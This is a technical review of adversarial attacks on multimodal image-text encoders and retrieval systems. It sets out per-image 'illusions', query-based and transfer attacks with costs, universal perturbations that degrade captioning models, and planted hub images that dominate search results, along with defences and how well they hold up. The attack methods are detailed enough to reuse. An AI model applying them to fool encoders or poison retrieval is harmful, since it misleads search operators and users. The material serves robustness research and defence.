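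The effect carries over less completely to systems with a more elaborate connection between encoder and language model. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) optimised visible and infrared images to attack classification, then reused them unchanged on models such as LLaVA and BLIP-2. The attacker's target appeared in the captions for 30% of the visible images and 41% of the infrared ones. In answers to questions about the objects shown, the rates were 23% and 47%. These models also use the patch vectors, which an attack on the classification vector doesn't necessarily control.

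*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that the encoder matters most. Perturbations meant only to spoil the output transferred well between models with related encoders but poorly between models with unrelated encoders, even when the models shared a language model.

### Attacks without the encoder's parameters

The white-box attack may not require knowledge of the downstream task, but it needs the encoder's gradients. Zhang and colleagues measured how effective the attack remains without them, using ε = 16/255 throughout.

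| Access | Encoder attacked | Success | Mean cosine similarity: false match / true pair | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | ImageBind | 100% | 0.96 / 0.29 | – |
| Transfer from two substitutes | ImageBind | 100% | – | – |
| Queries only | ImageBind | 98% | 0.26 / 0.29 | 18,942 |
| Queries only | Amazon Titan | 30% | 0.40 / 0.47 | 20,919 |
| Queries after a start from substitutes | Amazon Titan | 42% | 0.42 / 0.47 | 18,019 |

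The transfer attack averages the loss over several substitute models. Its perfect score on ImageBind is largely due to the similarity between ImageBind and one of the two substitutes. ImageBind builds on a Vision Transformer version of CLIP, and the substitute was a Vision Transformer from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Perturbations made with that substitute alone also scored 100% on ImageBind but only 1% on AudioCLIP, which descends from a convolutional CLIP. Adding a convolutional substitute raised the AudioCLIP score to 90%, but that result was for a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, and the perturbations did not transfer to the finished one.

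With query access the attacker has no gradient. The team used the Square attack, which makes random changes to the image within the budget and keeps those that improve the score. If $c_t$ is the image's similarity to the target and $c_j$ its similarity to each of the other labels, the search tries to reduce

$$-c_t+\log\sum_{j} e^{c_j}$$

so that the target moves closer and its competitors move away. (The published formula has a minus sign before the logarithm, which contradicts the paper's own description of the method.) Zero-shot classification compares the target only with these competitors, so a similarity of 0.26 was enough to fool ImageBind 98% of the time.

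Image generation required a stronger match, and none of the pictures generated from these weaker illusions received the target label. After the full 100,000 queries per image, the similarity rose to 0.37 and the success rate for generated pictures rose to 38%. An attacker with only query access therefore needs far fewer queries to get a picture mislabelled than to control what a generator produces from it.

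### The Titan test

Amazon kept Titan's architecture and training secret, and only 3% of the perturbations made on substitute models worked on it directly. Using them as starting points for the query search raised its success from 15 of 50 images (30%) to 21 (42%). A difference of six images is thin evidence on its own that this warm start helps, but a separate experiment also found a benefit. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacked an ordinary ImageNet classifier that returned only labels, and starting from a perturbation made with CLIP cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350.

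Amazon charged $0.00006 per image query, so Zhang and colleagues put the cost at $1.08 per image with the warm start and $1.26 without. These averages probably leave out the failed runs. The search stopped before its limit of 100,000 queries only if it fooled the classifier, so counting the 29 failures would have raised the average to at least 58,000 queries. Including them raises the cost to about $9 per successful image, which is still cheap. At the price they quote for Google's embedding at the time, $0.0025 per query, 18,000 queries would have cost about $45. Detection may be a bigger obstacle than cost, since a provider could notice one customer submitting thousands of nearly identical pictures.

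The false matches on Titan also scored lower on average than true ones, at 0.42 compared with 0.47. They changed the label in a zero-shot test, but many genuine pictures would have ranked above them in an image search.

### Evidence on later encoders

The Titan result belongs to the generation before Nova and Gemini Embedding 2, and there appears to be no published test that measures the same attack on either. Researchers have tested other commercial systems in related ways:

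- *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) attacked image search at Pinecone, a vector-database company, with images perturbed on an OpenCLIP model. The planted image came first for 7.5% of queries and among the top five for 31.7%. The queries were pictures, and the aim was to create a hub.
- *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) matched images to a target on substitute encoders and reports over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. These are chat models, which return text instead of vectors.
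- *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) attacked eight embedding models, some of them proprietary, by adding words to documents. Its test with images used only OpenCLIP.
- *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) tested commercial Gemini and Cohere embeddings, but to see how much of a picture's content their vectors reveal.

*One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) provides more direct evidence from open encoders. It studied systems that store document pages as images, retrieve the best match for a question and pass it to a language model. The attacker perturbed one image at ε = 8/255 so that it would match a chosen question and make the language model give a chosen answer. With white-box access, the image ranked first in every trial with CLIP. With two newer document encoders, it ranked first in 40 to 60% of trials for ColPali and 60 to 80% for GME. Each setting had only five starting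 images, so 40% means two out of five. The lower figures may also partly reflect the compromise between the attack's two aims.

In that study, perturbations made on other models did not transfer to any encoder, including CLIP, and never brought the image into the top five. Images that Gemini 2.5 Flash generated to suit the question ranked first in all trials with CLIP and GME and in 60% of trials with ColPali. The paper attributes part of this success to words written in the images. The visible attack from the previous section may therefore work better against an unfamiliar modern encoder.

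A 2026 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, still lists the shared embedding space as a critical vulnerability and cites adversarial illusions as an example. The evidence for that assessment is strong when attackers have white-box access, but much weaker when an outsider attacks a current commercial encoder.

### JPEG compression

The perturbation consists of small, precisely chosen pixel changes, which further changes to the image might remove. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail that people hardly notice. When Zhang and colleagues compressed every image before encoding it, the success rate fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. The perturbations in this test were weaker than those in the white-box table, with 200 optimisation steps and an average similarity of 0.77 on ImageBind.

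An attacker who expects JPEG compression can include it in the optimisation. JPEG rounds numbers off, and rounding has no useful gradient, so the team replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation during the attack. After real JPEG compression, the resulting images succeeded 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP. Most also worked without compression.

The defence did weaken the attack. After compression, the similarity on ImageBind was 0.40, about half of what the original attack had reached without compression. That is still above the 0.29 for true pairs, but the query experiment suggests that a match of this strength would control a generated image much less reliably.

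Attackers may get past such filters even without adapting to them. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested transfer attacks on image-text retrieval and found that JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels were poor defences. Altering every input also harms honest users. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, JPEG compression, blurring and similar changes cut the share of queries that returned the correct image first by an average of 14.1%.

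### Comparing an image with altered copies of itself

A defender can also detect a perturbed image by altering copies of it and checking how much the vector changes. Flipping or slightly blurring an ordinary photograph should barely change its vector, but should disrupt a perturbation tuned to exact pixels. Zhang and colleagues compared ImageBind's vector for each image with the vectors of six altered copies. The average similarity was 0.88 for unperturbed images and 0.37 for illusions, which makes the illusions easy to spot.

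The JPEG-resistant images scored 0.78. The attack was designed to withstand only one of the six alterations, yet it made the vectors more stable under all of them, presumably because a change that survives compression depends less on exact pixel values. If the scores are normally distributed with the reported standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.09, a threshold of 0.83 would flag about 23% of the unperturbed images and miss about 29% of the perturbed ones, which is too inaccurate for a large collection. The check worked better on AudioCLIP, where the averages were 0.89 and 0.68, but an attacker who optimised against all six alterations would probably narrow that difference too.

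Salman and colleagues propose a similar test, which adds random noise to an image and treats the image as modified if its label changes. They report that the test works consistently on their own perturbed images, which they did not design to withstand noise.

### Rebuilding the image

Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, defend against the attack by replacing the suspect image with ten reconstructions. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and redraws it with some randomness, makes the reconstructions. The system processes each one and takes a majority vote on the results. In their test on ImageBind and BindDiffusion, the attacker's label appeared on 62% of generated pictures without the defence and on none with it.

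JPEG compression also brought that figure to zero in the same test, so these particular images were easy to block. But the autoencoder with voting restored the correct label for 43% of the pictures, compared with 25% for JPEG and 32% for the best of the other simple alterations. The generator got only 42% of unattacked images right, so the new defence brought accuracy back to about its normal level.

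Akbarian and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, optimising through the autoencoder for 3,000 steps. It failed on every image, and most similarities stayed below 0.19. They attribute this to the autoencoder disrupting gradients. But JPEG's rounding also disrupts gradients, and a smooth substitute solved that problem. They did not try such a substitute or a query attack, which needs no gradients, and elsewhere in the paper they assume an attacker who can't optimise through the autoencoder. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't yet show that the defence would withstand a determined attacker.

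### Is there a safe pixel bound?

Certified robustness would be a stronger defence because it comes with a proof that no change within a given bound can alter a model's output by more than a stated amount. For an encoder, two images that differ by less than some δ would have vectors that differ by less than some γ, but Zhang and colleagues argue that no choice of δ can be right.

Zhang and colleagues adapt an argument that Tramèr and colleagues made about image classifiers in 2020. Suppose the designer measures the difference between two images by the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues show one pair of images that differ by more than 0.3 but look alike, and another pair that differ by less than 0.3 but look like different things. The bound δ would have to be larger than 0.3 to cover the first pair and smaller than 0.3 to keep the second pair apart, so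 no value works for both. If δ is too small, the encoder remains open to larger perturbations, and if it is too large, the encoder has to treat different images as the same.

The largest pixel change measures how far pixel values move but not the pattern they form, so a larger change can affect an image's meaning less than a smaller one. For example, brightening a whole photograph by 80 steps out of 255 (0.31) leaves its meaning intact, while darkening selected pixels in a photograph of a grey wall by 70 steps (0.27) is enough to write a legible word on it.

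The argument rules out a perfect bound, but a useful one may still exist. Zhang and colleagues' usual budget of 16/255 is about 0.06, far below the disputed value. An encoder with a strict enough guarantee up to 0.06 would stop every attack within that budget, and changes that small alter the meaning of few pictures. Salman and colleagues set no per-pixel limit, so some of their images would probably fall outside the guarantee, but forcing attackers to make larger and more visible changes would still be worthwhile.

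Zhang and colleagues have a second objection, which applies to small bounds too. A classifier only has to keep its label the same when an image is perturbed, but the designer of an encoder doesn't know which distinctions later users will need. A user may need to distinguish two bird species whose pictures differ in a few faint markings, and a guarantee that nearby images have nearby vectors could blur the difference. They expected adversarial training, which trains the encoder on perturbed examples, to reduce accuracy significantly, but they did not test it.

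## One perturbation against many encoders

An adversarial illusion is optimised for a single image, so the attacker has to repeat the optimisation for each new one. A universal perturbation is a pattern of small pixel changes that an attacker computes once and can add to any image. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed such patterns on pools of up to 64 public encoders and tested them on nine others. The best pattern removed about three quarters of the classification accuracy of these unseen encoders.

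### How the attack builds the pattern

The basic version has no target. It tries to move every image's vector away from its usual place. Let δ be the pattern, x an image and $f_1,\dots,f_k$ the substitute image encoders. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)\right]\quad\text{with every } |\delta_j|\le\varepsilon$$

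where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over many images. No labels or captions appear in the formula. Each encoder contributes only a similarity, so the attacker can combine encoders whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions. A targeted version maximises the similarity between the altered images and one chosen text.

Running 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so the attack uses only a few at a time. Huang and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines while playing them. Each encoder gets the score

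$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity between altered and original images in encoder i, so it is high if the pattern has not yet fooled that encoder. The second term is a bonus that is larger for encoders the attack has rarely used, where $n_i$ counts the uses of encoder i and n counts all uses. If n is 1,000, an encoder with 50 uses gets a bonus of 0.53 and one with 100 uses gets 0.37. The attack therefore favours the first encoder unless its average similarity is at least 0.16 lower.

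At each step, the attack uses the highest-scoring encoders and a batch of 1,024 ImageNet photographs. It changes every value of the pattern by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average similarity, and keeps all values within ε = 12/255. The pattern is finished after one pass through ImageNet, or about 1,250 steps.

The smallest pool had 16 encoders, four each from two convolutional families (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two sizes of Vision Transformer. The larger pools had 32 and 64. The attack used 4, 8 or 16 encoders per step, depending on the pool. With the smallest pool, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 days on a graphics processor instead of 8 days.

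### Results on unseen encoders

Five of the nine test encoders were OpenAI's original CLIP models. The other four came from SigLIP, EVA-CLIP, CLIPA and MetaCLIP, later projects that changed CLIP's loss, training procedure or data. The tests covered zero-shot classification on eight datasets and retrieval on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

The success rate in these tests is the share of the original score that the pattern removes, so a fall in accuracy from 60% to 15% is a success rate of 75%. The comparison included Meta-UAP, an earlier universal attack that uses three ImageNet classifiers as substitutes, and ETU and C-PGC, which each use one CLIP encoder. The figures are success rates averaged over the nine encoders.

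| Attack | Eight classification datasets | ImageNet alone | Finding the caption for an image | Finding the image for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-UAP | 50.8 | 30.9 | 42.5 | 34.1 |
| ETU | 49.8 | 34.1 | 40.2 | 32.8 |
| C-PGC | 51.6 | 40.4 | 43.8 | 35.7 |
| X-Transfer's loss, 1 encoder | 48.4 | 31.2 | 42.3 | 34.5 |
| X-Transfer, pool of 16 | 69.2 | 56.0 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| X-Transfer, pool of 32 | 73.6 | 62.8 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
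| X-Transfer, pool of 64 | 75.6 | 63.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |

With a single substitute, the new attack was no better than the old ones, so its advantage comes from the pool. Picking encoders at random from the smallest pool already brought success to 66.9%, and the scoring rule added only 2.3 points. These figures don't support Huang and colleagues' view that the rule deserves most of the credit. A larger pool did not help every attack. ETU, which uses a more specialised loss, had a success rate of 48.2% with the pool of 16, slightly below its usual result.

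The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The strongest pattern scored 97.8% on CIFAR-100, a set of thumbnails, but 57.1% on STL-10, which has larger pictures. Enlarged thumbnails contain little detail, so the pattern may dominate them more. One of OpenAI's encoders labelled 99.2% of the altered CIFAR-100 pictures as rays (the fish). On ImageNet, its most common label, "jay", accounted for only 18%.

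None of the nine test encoders was in a pool, but some were closely related to encoders that were. The pool of 64 contained a larger SigLIP encoder trained on the same data as the SigLIP test encoder, and near relatives of the EVA-CLIP, CLIPA and MetaCLIP test encoders. OpenAI's five encoders are a stricter test because OpenAI trained them on a private collection that no encoder in the pools had used. The averages combine both groups, although Huang and colleagues report that their attack beat the earlier ones on every encoder. Results also depended on architecture, with patterns made on ResNets working poorly on Vision Transformers and patterns made on Vision Transformers working better on ResNets.

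### From labels to captions

Huang and colleagues also added the patterns to images given to four models that generate text. They made the patterns without access to these models or their encoders. The table shows the percentage by which the patterns reduced the original score for captions on MSCOCO and for answers on OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures.

| Model | Image encoder | Captions: best earlier attack | Captions: pool of 64 | Answers: best earlier attack | Answers: pool of 64 |
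|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 22.9 | 53.3 | 13.4 | 28.3 |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 17.2 | 29.6 | 11.7 | 31.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 12.1 | 28.6 | 6.3 | 17.6 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 13.0 | 64.1 | 17.2 | 53.7 |

The results differ a lot even between models with the same encoder, so the parts after the encoder also affect how much an attack lowers a model's score. The new attack was not always the strongest. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs, it lowered MiniGPT-4's score by only 4.0%, while an older attack lowered it by 8.7%.

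The targeted version gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues tried ten target texts, adding each one to the list of possible labels. With the largest pool, the unseen encoders assigned the target label to 80.4% of the altered images on average. In image search, an altered picture ranked about 168th out of 3,900 for the target text, which is near the top but further down than most people would scroll. By contrast, an illusion made for one picture with white-box access can rank first. Captions included parts of the target text. When it described a great white shark flying over a bridge, all four models mentioned a shark in their captions of a city skyline. Such inputs can also affect safety behaviour in chat models.

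### Why a shared encoder changes the risk

Perturbations also transfer between separately trained models, but they lose much of their effect. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation*, tested this on ImageNet with CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. Perturbations made on the classifier cut its own accuracy from 76.5% to 6.0%, but CLIP's only from 59.0% to 41.9%. A simple attack made on CLIP cut the classifier's accuracy to 54.3%. In both cases, the other model lost about 29% of its original accuracy. A more elaborate attack on CLIP, which alternated between updating the perturbation and rewording the text prompts, cut the classifier's accuracy to 25.3%.

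Many text-image systems, such as OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, contain the same public encoder. An attacker who knows or guesses the encoder can run a white-box attack on it, and the resulting image may work against every product that uses it. Operators can't easily fix the problem, because switching to another encoder means recomputing every stored vector and retraining whatever depends on them.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well an attack works when it uses only the encoder, without the language model or the user's question. The attack computes a separate perturbation for each image by minimising the cosine similarity between the original and altered patch vectors, which LLaVA passes to its language model. It does not use the summary vector.

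At ε = 4/255, the attack reduced the average caption score of OpenFlamingo-9B and two versions of LLaVA by 94.5%, from 104.8 to 5.8. On TextVQA, where models answer questions about text in pictures, accuracy fell by 75.7%, from 33.3% to 8.1%. On VQAv2, whose questions are more general, it fell by only 45.2%. Mei and colleagues suggest that for these questions the models rely more on the wording and less on the picture.

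The mathematics explains why the language model can't escape the change. If a linear layer with weights W connects the encoder to the language model, and the attack changes the patch vectors by Δz, then

$$\lVert \Delta z\,W\rVert \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$, the smallest singular value of W, is the least by which the layer can scale any input. Mei and colleagues measured about 0.6 in LLaVA, so at least 60% of the change reaches the language model. The bound says nothing about how the language model will respond, which only the experiments show.

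A second calculation suggests attacking the patch vectors rather than the summary vector. For n patches, an attack on the summary vector should disturb the patch vectors by no more than about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as much as it disturbs the summary vector, which is 19% for 256 patches. The proof simplifies the network considerably, but the experimental results are consistent with it. Attacking the summary vector lowered the caption score of LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter version from 115.5 to 25.5, and attacking the patch vectors lowered it to 7.1.

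That last result is a loss of 94%. Huang and colleagues' universal pattern lowered LLaVA's caption score by 29.6% with three times the pixel budget. Mei and colleagues' attacker knew the encoder and tailored the change to each picture, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how much those two advantages help.

An attack on the encoder also carries over between tasks. Mei and colleagues ran a conventional white-box attack on the whole of LLaVA, aimed at its answers to VQAv2 questions. It reduced accuracy on those questions to 25.3%, lower than the 38.4% under the encoder attack. But when they reused the same images for captioning, the captioning score was still 58.5, compared with 7.1 under the encoder attack.

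### When developers have changed the encoder

Developers often train a downloaded encoder further, which can make an attack on the original much less effective. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested two models built on CLIP. DenseCLIP finds and outlines objects, and ZegCLIP assigns every pixel to a category. Each perturbation was made for a single image, with ε = 8/255.

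An attack made on CLIP cut the share of images that CLIP matched to the right caption from 46.2% to 0.1%, but removed only 15.8% of DenseCLIP's detection score. An attack made on DenseCLIP reduced its detection score to zero, but removed only 9.0% of CLIP's retrieval score. The attacks transferred poorly even though the two models share an ancestor. Part of the reason may be that detection depends on where things are in the picture, while CLIP's retrieval uses one vector for the whole image.

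Optimising against both models at once did not solve the problem, because the gradients often pointed in different directions and the detector's gradient dominated. Liu and colleagues therefore attacked the models one after the other, with a perturbation budget of 6/255 for the detector and then 2/255 for CLIP. This removed 78.8% of the detection score and 99.5% of the retrieval score. (Another table in the paper gives 89.8% for detection with the same settings, but 78.8% matches the reported scores.) For ZegCLIP and its parent, the method removed 74.9% and 91.7% of their respective scores. These results show that one altered image can defeat two systems with different tasks, but not that attacks transfer, since the attacker needs the parameters of both models.

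Mei and colleagues found similar limits on transfer between text-generating models. With ε = 16/255, perturbations made on the original CLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's caption score from 96.7 to 55.2, but mPLUG-Owl2's only from 132.3 to 124.9 and Qwen-VL's from 138.5 to 131.2. Perturbations made on the encoder inside mPLUG-Owl2 lowered LLaVA's score only from 115.5 to 114.5. Mei and colleagues suspect that further training has made such encoders too specialised to serve as good substitutes.

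The best substitute in their tests was FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist perturbation. Attacks built using FARE lowered the three scores to 8.9, 88.0 and 101.4. Mei and colleagues explain that faint, model-specific noise doesn't work on FARE, so an attack must make larger changes to the features, which also disturb other encoders. Publishing a hardened encoder may therefore help attackers against systems that still use ordinary ones.

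### Visibility

A budget of 12/255 is three times the 4/255 that people tend not to notice. Many of Huang and colleagues' patterns resemble buildings with scraps of illegible writing, and the shapes become easier to recognise as the attack becomes more effective. In their examples, the text-generating models often described altered landscapes as book or album covers. A pattern made on encoders for satellite images looked like satellite imagery, so the shapes probably reflect the substitutes' training data.

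Stronger transfer generally requires larger changes to the image. Mei and colleagues found an average distance between original and altered images of 4.4 for their attack and 15.3 for M-Attack, the method behind the GPT-4o results in the previous section. In one example, M-Attack left word-shaped marks in the sky.

Defenders can also take advantage of attackers reusing one pattern. Huang and colleagues have published their patterns in X-TransferBench, a library that lets anyone apply one with three lines of code. An operator can download these patterns and check incoming pictures for them. This would catch copies, but an attacker could compute a new pattern.

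### Closed commercial models

All the models that Huang and colleagues attacked have public weights, and the four text-generating ones date from 2023. The success rates therefore don't indicate how often the attack would work on Nova, Gemini Embedding 2 or other commercial encoders of 2026. Perturbations made for individual images have had mixed results against commercial models. They rarely transferred directly to Amazon's Titan, but M-Attack usually succeeded against OpenAI's chat models.

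A commercial encoder's vulnerability probably depends most on how closely it resembles the public ones. A company that uses a public encoder unchanged is exposed to the white-box attack, even if the rest of its product is secret. An encoder that a company has trained from scratch, or heavily retrained, should be harder to attack with public substitutes, as the results for mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL suggest. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of encoder a product uses.

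## One image that answers thousands of search queries

An adversarial illusion matches one chosen text, but a single perturbed picture can match most of the texts that people type into an image search. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* describes pictures that each ranked first for about 21,000 of 25,000 queries, almost all of them unrelated to the picture. Such a picture is a hub, an item whose vector is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. The attacker only has to add it to the collection, as any seller on a shopping site can, without altering the encoder's training data.

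### Why hubs exist

Hubs also appear without an attacker. *TowerBridge* (2026) measured them in 21 CLIP models. In the median model, 28.1% of the text searches that returned a wrong image returned a hub. An edit to the model's weights lowered this share to 18.7%.

The cause is geometric. Suppose that the vectors $x_i$ are independent draws from one distribution with centre μ, and let V be their total variance, added up over all dimensions. The average squared distances are

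$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2 = V,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 = 2V$$

so a vector is typically about 1.4 times as far from another vector as from the centre. In two dimensions this hardly matters, because distances vary so much that most points have some neighbour closer than the centre. In hundreds of dimensions, each distance adds up many small contributions whose variations largely cancel out, and almost every pair ends up near the typical distance. The centre is then closer to most vectors than any of their neighbours.

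*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for normally distributed data. In the paper's simulations, the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour in 10 dimensions, but in 1,000 dimensions it could be the nearest neighbour of every vector. Adding more data weakens the effect because vectors then have more close neighbours.

Real items that lie slightly nearer the centre than the rest become natural hubs, but their advantage is modest because hardly any lie very close to it. Li and colleagues found that region almost empty in real text embeddings, which leaves the best position free for an attacker.

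### Moving one image to the centre

The attacker collects 100 sample queries, computes their vectors $q_1,\dots,q_n$ with the text encoder and averages them to get a centre c. The rest is the attack behind adversarial illusions, with c as the target instead of the vector of a single text. For any vector v of length 1,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(v,q_i)=v\cdot c=\lVert c\rVert\cos(v,c)$$

Moving the image towards c therefore raises its average similarity to all the queries and takes no more work than matching one text.

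The main test used ImageBind, with 5,000 MSCOCO photographs as the collection and their 25,000 captions as queries. To make each hub, the team picked a random photograph from the collection, perturbed it for 1,000 steps within ε = 16/255 and added the result to the collection. They made 100 hubs this way. The average cosine similarities were as follows.

| Pair | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A photograph and an arbitrary caption | 0.014 |
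| Two arbitrary captions | 0.219 |
| A photograph and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The perturbed image and the captions | 0.392 |
| The centre of the captions and the captions | 0.454 |

A vector exactly at the centre has the highest possible average similarity to the queries, $\lVert c\rVert$, which is roughly the square root of the average similarity between two queries. That average was 0.219, and its square root is 0.47, close to the measured 0.454. The perturbed image reached 86% of that maximum, so its cosine similarity to the centre was about 0.86.

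A typical caption is thus closer to the hub (0.392) than to the photograph it describes (0.311). As with adversarial illusions, the modality gap makes this possible. An image whose embedding moves to the middle of the text region can be closer to captions than their own photographs are, even if it doesn't match any caption especially well.

To rank first for a query, the hub has to outrank the best of 5,000 photographs, so beating the average true match isn't always enough. It still came first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. The next table gives percentages of queries for all four encoders tested.

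| Encoder | Correct image first, before | Correct image first, after | Hub first | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4 | 10.9 | 85.1 | 99.0 |
| OpenCLIP, Vision Transformer | 48.5 | 11.3 | 84.4 | 98.9 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 28.3 | 1.4 | 97.6 | 99.7 |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8 | 8.8 | 62.0 | 87.5 |

A hub takes up only one place in the results. ImageBind ranked the correct photograph in the top ten for 79.8% of queries after the attack, compared with 81.0% before, so most users could still find it by looking a little further down. An attacker who added ten hubs could presumably fill the top ten.

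A fixed-label classifier has no equivalent weakness because its decision boundaries don't change after training. A perturbed picture gets a wrong label, but the labels of other pictures stay the same. In a search, an image's rank depends on everything else in the collection, so one new item can change the top result for every query, including future ones.

The attack needs neither a large pixel budget nor many sample queries. The hub came first for 62.8% of queries with ε = 8/255 and for 91.5% with ε = 64/255, and using more than 100 sample queries hardly helped. The choice of target mattered much more. When the team aimed at the most central sample query instead of the average of them all, the hub came first for only 11.8% of queries, which fits the finding that real items don't lie at the centre.

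### When the query is a picture

Some services let people search with a photograph. The team tested the attack on this kind of search, using a collection of 200 bird photographs, one per species, and 5,724 other bird photographs as queries. A hub made with white-box access to ImageBind ranked first for 5.5% of queries, and one made for OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer ranked first for 4.1%. The smaller collection should have made the attack easier, so image-to-image search seems to resist hubs better.

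The team's explanation is that images lie close to other images. Two arbitrary images have an average similarity of 0.292 in ImageBind, compared with 0.014 for an image and an arbitrary text. By the formula above, a picture at the exact centre of the images would have an average similarity of about 0.54 to them. That is well above the 0.311 for a true image-text pair, but two photographs of the same bird species probably have a similarity above 0.54, so the correct match usually ranks higher.

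The hub rarely came first, but it was among the top ten results for 87.7% of queries with ImageBind and 90.7% with OpenCLIP. The top ten is 5% of this small collection, however, and the hub would probably rank lower in a larger one with more close matches.

### Hubs for a single topic

Users and operators would soon notice an image that turns up in every search, so a seller of hiking boots might prefer one that appears only in searches for outdoor holidays. To make such a hub, the attacker averages the embeddings of only the queries about that topic.

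The team defined topics in two ways. First, they chose 100 words for visible things and aimed a hub at the average vector of all the captions containing each word. These hubs came first for 28.6% of the captions with their word, were among the top ten for 61.7%, and almost never appeared for other captions. Second, they used an algorithm to sort the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of similar vectors and aimed a hub at the centre of each cluster. These hubs came first for every caption in their cluster. Captions that share a word can describe quite different scenes, so their average is a weaker target than the centre of a tight cluster.

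The cluster hubs appeared more often in unrelated searches. They ranked first for 8.6% of unrelated captions, or roughly 2,100 queries, about 20 times as many as the strongest natural hub.

The perfect score also calls for caution, because the team apparently tested each hub on the same captions they had averaged to make it. However, a separate experiment showed that topic hubs also work on queries the attacker hasn't seen. It used hubs built from other datasets' texts and tested them on MSCOCO captions in the same cluster. The hubs came first for 96.7% of these captions when the texts described sounds, 91.1% when they described videos and 71.6% when they described birds.

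### What the attacker has to know

A universal hub, one aimed at all queries, depends more on good sample queries, so an attacker would benefit from finding out what people search for on the site. Hubs built from video descriptions ranked first for 35.8% of the MSCOCO captions, those built from descriptions of sounds for 10.6%, and those built from descriptions of birds for 4.8%. Even 4.8% is about 1,200 queries, but it is far below 85.1%.

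The attack's success also depends on the encoder. The team treated each of the four encoders in turn as unknown and used the other three as substitutes. The hubs came first for 76.9% of search queries on ImageBind and 76.2% on OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer, but for 0.2% or less on AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP's ResNet-50. ImageBind and OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer are closely related, and each was among the substitutes for the other. When the team could only query the target encoder, hubs made with 100,000 queries came first for 0.7% to 5.0% of captions.

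The most realistic test used a Pinecone tutorial application that runs a proprietary version of CLIP. It searched the same bird photographs and, as noted earlier, ranked the planted image first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. By chance, one picture among 201 would come first for 0.5% of queries and reach the top five for 2.5%.

When the attacker had white-box access to OpenCLIP, the hub reached the top five for 61.0% of queries, so not having the exact encoder roughly halved that rate. The hub ranked first more often on Pinecone (7.5% of queries) than in the white-box test (4.1%), probably because Pinecone's application was worse at ranking correct photographs first. It did so for only 25.4% of queries, compared with 59.5% for OpenCLIP.

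The test shows that a hub can work against an encoder the attacker has never seen. But it used a tutorial with only 200 photographs, much smaller than a commercial catalogue, and did not include text queries, where hubs are strongest. All the encoders the team had access to date from 2023 or earlier, and none is a single-transformer model like Gemini Embedding 2.

### Rescaling scores with a bank of queries

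A hub matches too many queries, so a search system can compare each image's score for a new query with its scores for typical ones. Query-bank normalisation does this with a stored bank of typical queries. If $s_j$ is the similarity of image j to the new query, and $p_{j1},\dots,p_{jK}$ are its similarities to the K bank queries closest to it, the new score is

$$\frac{e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\beta p_{jk}}}$$

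where β sets the strength of the correction. The system applies it only if the top-ranked image also came first for at least one bank query.

Suppose β is 20 and K is 10. A hub has a similarity of 0.39 to the new query and to all ten bank queries, so its new score is 0.1. A genuine photograph has a similarity of 0.31 to the new query but only 0.20 to its ten bank queries. Its new score is $e^{6.2}/(10\,e^{4})\approx 0.9$, so it now ranks above the hub.

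The team tested this on ImageBind. The figures are percentages of queries.

| Hub | Queries | Hub first, no defence | Hub first, with defence | Hub in top ten, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | 85.1 | 0.0 | 12.2 |
| One word | Captions with that word | 28.6 | 22.9 | 53.6 |
| One cluster | Captions in that cluster | 100.0 | 95.3 | 99.0 |
| One cluster | Unrelated captions | 8.6 | 0.1 | 7.6 |

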